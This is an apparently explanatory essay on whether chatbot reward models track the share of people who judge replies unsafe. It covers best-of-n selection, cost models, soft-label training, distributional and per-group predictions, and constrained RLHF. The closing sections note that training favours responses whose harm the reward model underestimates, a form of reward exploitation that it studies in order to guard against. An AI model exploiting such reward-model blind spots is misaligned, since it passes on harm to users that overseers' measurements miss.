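The effect on a chatbot is easiest to calculate when a developer has it write several replies to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. If scores and unsafe shares within a prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, a reply whose score is z standard deviations above average has an expected unsafe share that differs from the average by ρz standard deviations. A negative ρ therefore means a lower expected share. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean,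 so keeping that reply lowers the expected unsafe share by 0.35 standard deviations (0.2 × 1.77) if the correlation is −0.2, and by 1.24 if it is −0.7.

| Within-prompt correlation | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| −0.5 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| −0.7 | 0.72 | 1.24 | 1.64 |
| −1.0 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

If the replies to a prompt have an average unsafe share of 30% and a standard deviation of 15 points, the highest-scoring of 16 replies has an expected share of about 25% when the correlation is −0.2 and 11% when it is −0.7. That reply would have a lower share than a randomly drawn one only about 60% of the time at −0.2, compared with 83% at −0.7. Generating more replies can't realistically make up the difference, because a reward model at −0.2 would need several thousand to match what one at −0.7 achieves with four.

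How much a weak correlation matters depends on the prompt. If all the replies to a gardening question have unsafe shares within a few points of 2%, choosing among them with even a perfect reward model would hardly improve safety. The danger is greatest for risky prompts, where unsafe shares vary widely and less safe replies may score higher because they seem more helpful. If the correlation between score and unsafe share on those prompts is +0.2, picking the highest-scoring of 16 replies raises the expected unsafe share by 0.35 standard deviations. An average over all prompts could hide this increase completely.

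The same proportion applies to reinforcement learning. If scores are normally distributed and training raises their average by three standard deviations, the expected share of people who judge a response unsafe falls by 0.6 standard deviations when the correlation is −0.2 and by 2.1 when it is −0.7. A fall of 2.1 standard deviations would make the average share in the example negative, which is impossible, so the straight-line relationship can't hold that far.

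### What a strong correlation would leave open

A correlation of −0.80 would be a good result for the reward model, but it could hide a few serious errors. Suppose three of 350 responses have unsafe shares 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the reward model scores them two standard deviations above average when it should score them about two below. These errors would weaken the correlation only from −0.80 to about −0.71. A developer who picks the highest-scoring responses would keep selecting ones like those three.

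The overall correlation can also hide a complete failure for a minority. Suppose 10% of the population judges responses by standards unrelated to those of the other 90%, and the share who judge a response unsafe varies equally across responses in both groups. A reward model whose scores matched the majority's judgments perfectly would have a correlation of −0.99 with the overall share and zero with the minority's share. Real groups agree far more than this, but the example shows why each group needs its own correlation.

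A good result on one test also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured gender bias in two ways. They first compared sentences that differed only in using a male or a female pronoun, and ArmoRM scored the female version higher in about 51% of pairs, almost an even split. They also compared sentences that repeat a gender stereotype with sentences that contradict it. ArmoRM scored the stereotype higher in about two-thirds of pairs, the largest share among the five models they examined closely. The wording of the prompt can also reverse a result. Another model, InternLM2-7B, scored the sentence that contradicts the stereotype higher in 59% of pairs, but in only 45% after they added an explicit instruction to continue the text.

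A strong correlation on DICES would also not show whether the scores correctly rank replies to the same prompt, or whether anyone could convert a score into the share of people who judge a reply unsafe.

### Whether the unsafe share is the right standard

A developer could accept that its reward scores correlate weakly with the unsafe share and argue that a weak correlation is desirable. This argument is strongest where safety depends on facts. In the data that Elhassan and colleagues analysed, 90% of 1,226 answers about recordings of the heart's electrical activity failed on accuracy or harmlessness, mostly because the language models had misread the recording. Hardly anyone without medical training would have noticed, so the public might judge most of those answers safe, and a reward model that agreed with the public would be dangerous. Experts disagree too, as the three psychiatrists did,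 but on a question like this they at least have the relevant knowledge.

The share of people who judge a response unsafe can also understate harm to a small group. Suppose a chatbot insults a group that makes up 3% of the population. If everyone in the group judges the insult unsafe and 2% of other people do, the overall share is about 5%. If a political joke mildly annoys 20% of the public and they all judge it unsafe, a reward model that followed the shares would rank the insult as safer than the joke. Using the share among the people affected avoids this, but someone has to decide who is affected, and a survey of raters can't settle that. Majorities may also judge a response unsafe out of prejudice, for example when it is an ordinary story about an unpopular minority.

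A developer may also have a written policy that differs from public opinion. The law may forbid a reply that most people would tolerate, or a company may allow frank discussion of drugs or sex that many people dislike. A reward model that applies such a policy correctly is meant to give scores that differ from the public's judgements. It should be tested against careful judgements made under the policy, and a weak correlation with the unsafe share would only show how far the policy departs from public opinion.

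These are good reasons not to train every reward model to follow the public, but the comparison is still necessary. Developers and researchers often describe reward models as representing human preferences or human values, without saying which humans. A user can't tell from a score whether it reflects the preferences of a broad public, clinicians, or a small group of crowdworkers, or whether it also carries over leanings from the base model that no labeller expressed.

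A developer who calls a score a measure of human judgement should say whose judgement it measures and what those people were asked, and report how well the score matches their answers. The developer doesn't have to adopt those people's views. A company that makes a medical chatbot could report that its scores closely follow clinicians' ratings and only weakly follow the public's, and explain why it prefers the clinicians' ratings. But if the company claimed that its scores represented the public's judgement, the weak correlation would contradict that claim.

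## Making a reward model predict the unsafe share

If developers want a score to follow public judgement, they have to include that judgement in the training data. The simplest way is to collect safety labels separately from preferences. More demanding methods train the model on the proportion of raters who object, the whole spread of ratings, or the judgements of particular groups.

### A separate model for harm

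Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained one model on helpfulness and another, which they call a cost model, on harm. Crowdworkers labelled each response safe or unsafe, choosing "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The workers also compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Asking separately made them agree with one another more often, 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

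The cost model gives each response a number C that should rise with harm. For a pair in which a worker judged B more harmful than A, the training penalty is

−log σ(C_B − C_A) − log σ(s_A C_A) − log σ(s_B C_B)

where s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry comparison. The other two compare each response with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. Adding ten to every cost would now increase the penalty on all the safe responses, so the labels fix the constant that comparisons leave free under each prompt.

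If the penalty contained only the label terms, and many people labelled each response, σ(C) would equal the unsafe share. A cost of zero would then correspond to a share of 50%. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a response as safe whenever its cost is zero or less, which would include a response that 45% of people judge unsafe. Limiting the share to 20% would require a cost limit of −1.39.

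The comparison term distorts these values. Suppose 10% of people judge A unsafe and 30% judge B unsafe, and people who give both the same verdict choose the more harmful one at random. B is then chosen as more harmful in 60% of comparisons, which implies a cost gap of 0.41, while the labels imply a gap of 1.35. Minimising the whole penalty gives costs that correspond to shares of about 15% and 25%. The order is right, but the difference between the shares is half what it should be. Fitting a curve from costs to shares on some responses that many people have rated would correct this.

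On held-out data from all three rounds of the project, the cost model correctly predicted 86% of the safety labels and 70% of the harm comparisons. Training a chatbot with such models reduced the share of its responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful from 53% to 2.5%, but this doesn't measure how many people would judge a given response unsafe. Each response in the training data has only one safe-or-unsafe label, which can't be used to tell whether 5% or 45% of people would object to it.

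A dataset may also have few labellers and a narrow definition of "unsafe". The labels in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset for training cost models, come from a joint human and AI process with just over 28 annotators, according to *CourtGuard* (2026). When *CourtGuard* applied a stricter rubric, some labels flipped, mainly on responses that stated potentially harmful facts neutrally. A cost model trained on these labels estimates how that process would label a response under its own rules.

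Dai and colleagues also tried using an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost, but this reduced harm much less. One likely reason is that yes-or-no labels give little information about which of two unsafe responses is worse. The proportion of raters who object to each response provides that information without requiring raters to compare responses.

### Training on the proportion

Let q be the observed unsafe share and p the model's prediction. The cross-entropy loss with q as a "soft" target is

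L(p) = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

For a response that 30% of raters judge unsafe, the majority label is "safe", which sets q to zero. The two targets give very different losses:

| Prediction | Loss with the 30% share as target | Loss with the majority label as target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.39 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
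| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The slope of the loss is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), where p is the prediction and q is the target. When the target is the unsafe share, 0.30, the slope is negative below 0.30 and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at 0.30. When the target is the majority label, 0, the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches zero, so training pushes the model towards certainty that the response is safe, even though 30% of people judge it unsafe.

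To use this loss, the developer can keep the reward model's network and set the predicted unsafe share to p = σ(−r), so that a higher reward r still means a safer response. A share of 30% then corresponds to a reward of 0.85 for every prompt. The training target should be the share after reweighting to the target population, under an aggregation rule chosen beforehand, because otherwise the model learns to predict the share within the rater pool.

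Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tried soft targets on safety data. The model was DeBERTa, a small language model that Kohli trained to classify the conversations in DICES-990. It is a safety classifier and not a reward model, but the same loss would work for either. Kohli trained it on majority labels and on shares from random subsets of the raters, then compared its predictions with the full shares on other conversations:

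| Training target | Mismatch with the shares (KL divergence) | Correlation with rater disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.323 | 0.440 |
| Share among 3 raters | 0.082 | 0.645 |
| Share among 10 raters | 0.065 | 0.715 |
| Share among 20 raters | 0.061 | 0.736 |
| Share among 58 raters | 0.054 | 0.771 |

If the true share is 30%, predicting 5% gives a mismatch of about 0.32, while predicting 17% or 46% gives about 0.05. So the errors are still considerable with 58 raters.

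The fall in mismatch also overstates what the model learned. If shares average 30% with a standard deviation of 20 points, predicting 30% for every conversation would give a mismatch of about 0.10, so much of the improvement could come from no longer making extreme predictions. The other column, which compares the model's uncertainty about each conversation with how much the raters disagreed, is better evidence because giving every conversation the same prediction wouldn't improve it. However, this measure treats shares of 30% and 70% as equally contested, so it doesn't test whether the predictions rank responses by unsafe share.

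Kohli checked for the same problem in a larger experiment on pairs of sentences, where 100 people had judged whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Label smoothing is a free alternative to collecting many ratings. It mixes every majority label with the same small amount of uncertainty. Smoothing reduced the mismatch from 0.226 to 0.175 at best, while training on the real proportions reduced it to 0.136. Smoothing also did not improve the correlation with disagreement, which stayed below 0.49, whereas real proportions raised it to 0.64. Real proportions kept their advantage when Kohli tested the predictions against 20 raters whose answers were not used in training.

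Kohli calls the DICES experiment exploratory, and the result for 58 raters comes from a single run. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a reward model. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that majority labels made a hate-speech classifier overconfident about posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. It offers, as a hypothesis to test, that reward models may have the same problem.

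### Predicting the spread of ratings

A model has to predict the whole spread of ratings, not only the unsafe share, if we want to know how strongly people object or what the share would be under a stricter cut-off.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diverging Preferences* that the scores of ordinary reward models give little sign of disagreement among raters. They used two datasets of paired responses, with three to five raters per pair. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. If reward scores reflected disagreement, contested pairs should have smaller score gaps than pairs on which raters agreed. With ordinary reward models, a randomly chosen contested pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair only 40% to 49% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Training on every rater's answer instead of the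 majority's didn't help.

Their alternative predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response, as if raters' scores followed a bell curve. The difference between two responses' scores then also follows a bell curve. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. If response A's mean is half a point above response B's, both standard deviations are 1, and the two scores are independent, the model predicts that 50% of raters prefer A, 26% see a tie and 24% prefer B. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until such percentages match the raters' answers.

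This raised the detection rate to 62% on one dataset and 58% on the other, and the model picked the preferred response as often as ordinary reward models did. Another version, which predicts the proportion of raters who give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65%. Both are improvements, but the models still miss much of the disagreement. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, so the predicted spread mostly reflects differences in taste. A developer interested in safety would have to train the model on safety ratings.

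If ratings follow a bell curve, the unsafe share is the part of the curve below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0 and a mean rating of 1, the share is 16% when the standard deviation is 1 and 37% when it is 3. But the bell curve gives the wrong share when a small group objects strongly. Suppose 90% of people rate a response +1 and 10% rate it −3. A bell curve with the same mean and spread puts 31% of people below zero, about three times the true 10%. *Diffusion Reward Models* finds that real ratings often form clusters or opposite camps, which is a reason to predict the share of ratings in each category directly.

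Comparisons alone can't determine the mean and standard deviation of each response's score, because doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves the chance that A beats B unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse quality labels as anchors to fix this. Safe-or-unsafe labels could serve as anchors for safety scores.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, predict categories. Their model estimates the proportion of people who would place a response in each of six, and adding up the last three gives a predicted unsafe share:

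| Category | Reward |
|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 1 |
| Neutral, harmless | 0.5 |
| Not helpful, harmless | −1 |
| Helpful, harmful | −1 |
| Neutral, harmful | −1.5 |
| Not helpful, harmful | −3 |

The researchers use a loss based on optimal transport, which measures how far the predicted proportions must move to match the real ones, because cross-entropy would treat all wrong categories alike. The distance between two categories is the difference between their rewards. If 10% of people find a response neutral and harmless, predicting "not helpful, harmless" for them adds 0.15 to the loss, while predicting "not helpful, harmful" adds 0.35.

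With this reward table, the loss does not work for learning the unsafe share. "Not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both have a reward of −1, so the distance between them is zero. If 30% of people find a response helpful but harmful, the model can predict that this 30% find it unhelpful but harmless without increasing the loss, even though its predicted unsafe share is off by 30 points. Adding a fixed amount to the distance between any harmless category and any harmful one would solve the problem.

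The crowd in this study was also simulated. A commercial language model estimated the proportions, then imitated various people to revise them. Human evaluators preferred the resulting chatbot. When comparing five versions, they chose its answer 30% of the time and the answer from the version trained with an ordinary reward model 17% of the time. But this preference doesn't show that the predicted proportions matched those of any real population.

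Some evidence suggests that artificial proportions can mislead. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 people to label images of digits, some of which a model had generated to be ambiguous. For about a third of the generated images, the most common human answer differed from the original label. Models trained on the artificial proportions learned them easily but matched human uncertainty poorly. Labelling digits is far simpler than judging safety, and the researchers used small models, so the study points to a possible problem for reward models but doesn't show how large it would be.

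### Judges that state a proportion

A language model can also learn to write down a proportion. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state the probability p that a person would prefer response B to response A. During training, the judge sees one person's choice y, which is 1 for B and 0 for A, and receives the Brier reward

1 − (p − y)²

or zero if its answer contains no readable number. If 30% of people prefer B, the average reward is 1 − 0.3(1 − p)² − 0.7p². This comes to 0.70 for a prediction of 0, 0.75 for 0.50, and 0.79 for 0.30, which is the maximum. The judge therefore earns most by stating the true proportion, although it only ever sees individual choices. Replacing the choice with a yes-or-no answer about safety would make the judge predict an unsafe share, and a reward model could use the same formula.

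The table shows the typical error in the stated proportion (the square root of the mean squared error) for two fairly small language models, in percentage points:

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a probability, without training | 35 | 43 |
| Temperature scaling | 29 | 34 |
| Training with the Brier reward | 28 | 30 |

Temperature scaling divides the model's internal values by one number, fitted on labelled examples. It takes much less compute than retraining, and for Gemma it was almost as accurate and slightly better calibrated. But retraining made the Qwen judge less sensitive to the order of the two responses. The judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 50% of pairs before retraining and 90% after.

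The labels behind these errors came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered as different imagined people. The check against real people used 1,000 comparisons with three human raters each. The trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority of raters 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4, but this doesn't show how accurately either model predicts the proportion of people who hold a view. The study is good evidence that the training method works, but almost no evidence that the judges can predict that proportion in a human population.

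### Predictions for groups and individuals

An accurate prediction of the overall unsafe share can fail to show that the share is much higher in one group. One remedy is to give the model a separate output for each group. If q_g is the predicted share in group g and w_g is that group's proportion of the population, the overall share is the sum of w_g × q_g. The developer can then change the target population without retraining, as long as the training data included raters from every group in it.

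Few datasets have the necessary labels. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) collects verdicts on responses to prompts that combine text with an image. Raters judge each response in the legal and social context of a particular place, label it "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure", and rate severity on a five-point scale. They consult written standards in borderline cases, so their verdicts reflect those standards as well as local opinion.

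*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* takes a finer approach and models each DICES-350 rater separately. A developer could average such predictions over a chosen mix of raters to estimate the share of another population that would judge a response unsafe. But the researchers validated their method on labels from language models, so its accuracy for people is less certain. *PluriHarms* notes that PENGUIN, a project that tailors outputs to individual users' profiles, is limited in how well it can model conflicting views because it lacks judgements by several people on the same prompts.

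These methods are the most likely to capture minority objections, but also the least proven. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier researchers working on reward models for diverse preferences relied on simulated disagreement, whose features and frequencies they had invented. A model can do well on invented groups because their members behave consistently, which members of real groups often don't.

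### How many ratings each method needs

One hundred yes-or-no answers produce the same cross-entropy loss whether the developer enters them separately or as one proportion. A model can therefore learn to predict the unsafe share from one rating per response if the training data includes enough similar responses. But testing its prediction for a particular response requires many ratings of that response.

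| Method | Ratings used or needed for training |
|---|---|
| Cost model | One safety label per response, plus comparisons |
| Soft targets | 3 to 10 per response for most of the gain in mismatch, about 20 to 50 to learn which responses divide people |
| Mean and standard deviation | 3 to 5 per pair in the existing study |
| Six categories | No human ratings in the existing study; several per response would be a sensible start |
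| Calibrated judge | One per pair, with tens of thousands of pairs |
| Groups | A few per group and response, with many responses |
| Individuals | Dozens to hundreds from each person |

Li and colleagues' results with calibrated judges suggest spreading a fixed number of labels over many prompts. Judges trained on 50,000 prompts with one label each did better than judges trained on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. But the first group learned from the Brier reward and the second by imitating written answers, so the training method may explain part of the difference. Kohli's experiments don't test this tradeoff because they keep the responses fixed and vary only the number of raters.

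Testing any of the methods requires a few hundred held-out responses with at least 25 raters each, and preferably 50. Testing predictions for individual groups requires that many raters from each group. With five groups of 25 raters, 300 responses would require 37,500 ratings, about as many as DICES-350 contains.

### Using a predicted share

The simplest use is to subtract a penalty, training the chatbot to maximise r − νq, where r is a helpfulness score, q is the predicted unsafe share and ν is the weight on the penalty. With ν = 5, a response with a helpfulness score of 2.0 and an unsafe share of 30% gets 0.50, while one with a score of 1.0 and a share of 5% gets 0.75, so training favours the second.

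Choosing ν is hard. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on their cost model, from 0.01 to 100. Low and high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than a weight that changed during training. To set such a weight, the developer chooses a limit τ for the average share and updates the weight λ after each step:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average share − τ))

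Here η is a small step size. If the limit is 10% and the current average is 16%, λ rises and harm counts for more. Once the average falls below 10%, λ falls and training gives more weight to helpfulness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, which stops the training steps from growing as λ increases.

A limit on the average unsafe share can still allow responses that most people judge unsafe. If nine responses have shares of 2% and the tenth has 80%, the average is 9.8%, and the chatbot passes a 10% limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the standard limit as a limit on the average. Stricter versions listed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) include HC-RLHF, which requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. That paper's own method leaves the chatbot unchanged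 and applies the trade-off while the chatbot generates text.

A threshold on each response avoids the averaging problem, but it has to allow for prediction error. If predictions have a standard error of 10 points, a response with a true unsafe share of 25% gets past a 20% threshold 31% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 10% reduces this to 7%, but also blocks 31% of responses whose true share is 5%.

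To protect minorities, the developer can apply the limit to the group with the highest predicted share. If 5% of the whole population judges an insult unsafe, including everyone in the group it targets, the insult would pass a 20% limit on the overall share but fail the same limit applied to that group. However, the highest of several noisy predictions is usually too high. If the true share is 20% in each of five groups and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will average about 32%. Using a few broad groups with well-tested predictions reduces this error. The developer must also decide which groups to protect this way, because a limit on every group lets any one of them block content about the others.

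Whichever rule the developer chooses, training will favour responses whose unsafe share the reward model underestimates. Dai and colleagues therefore collected new labels on the chatbot's responses in each of three rounds, and from the second round they added prompts that had provoked failures. The cost model's accuracy on safety labels fell from 96% in the first round to 85% in the second, probably in part because the new cases were harder. A developer using a predicted share should also get new dense ratings of the trained chatbot's responses, especially the responses to risky prompts that the reward model rates safest.
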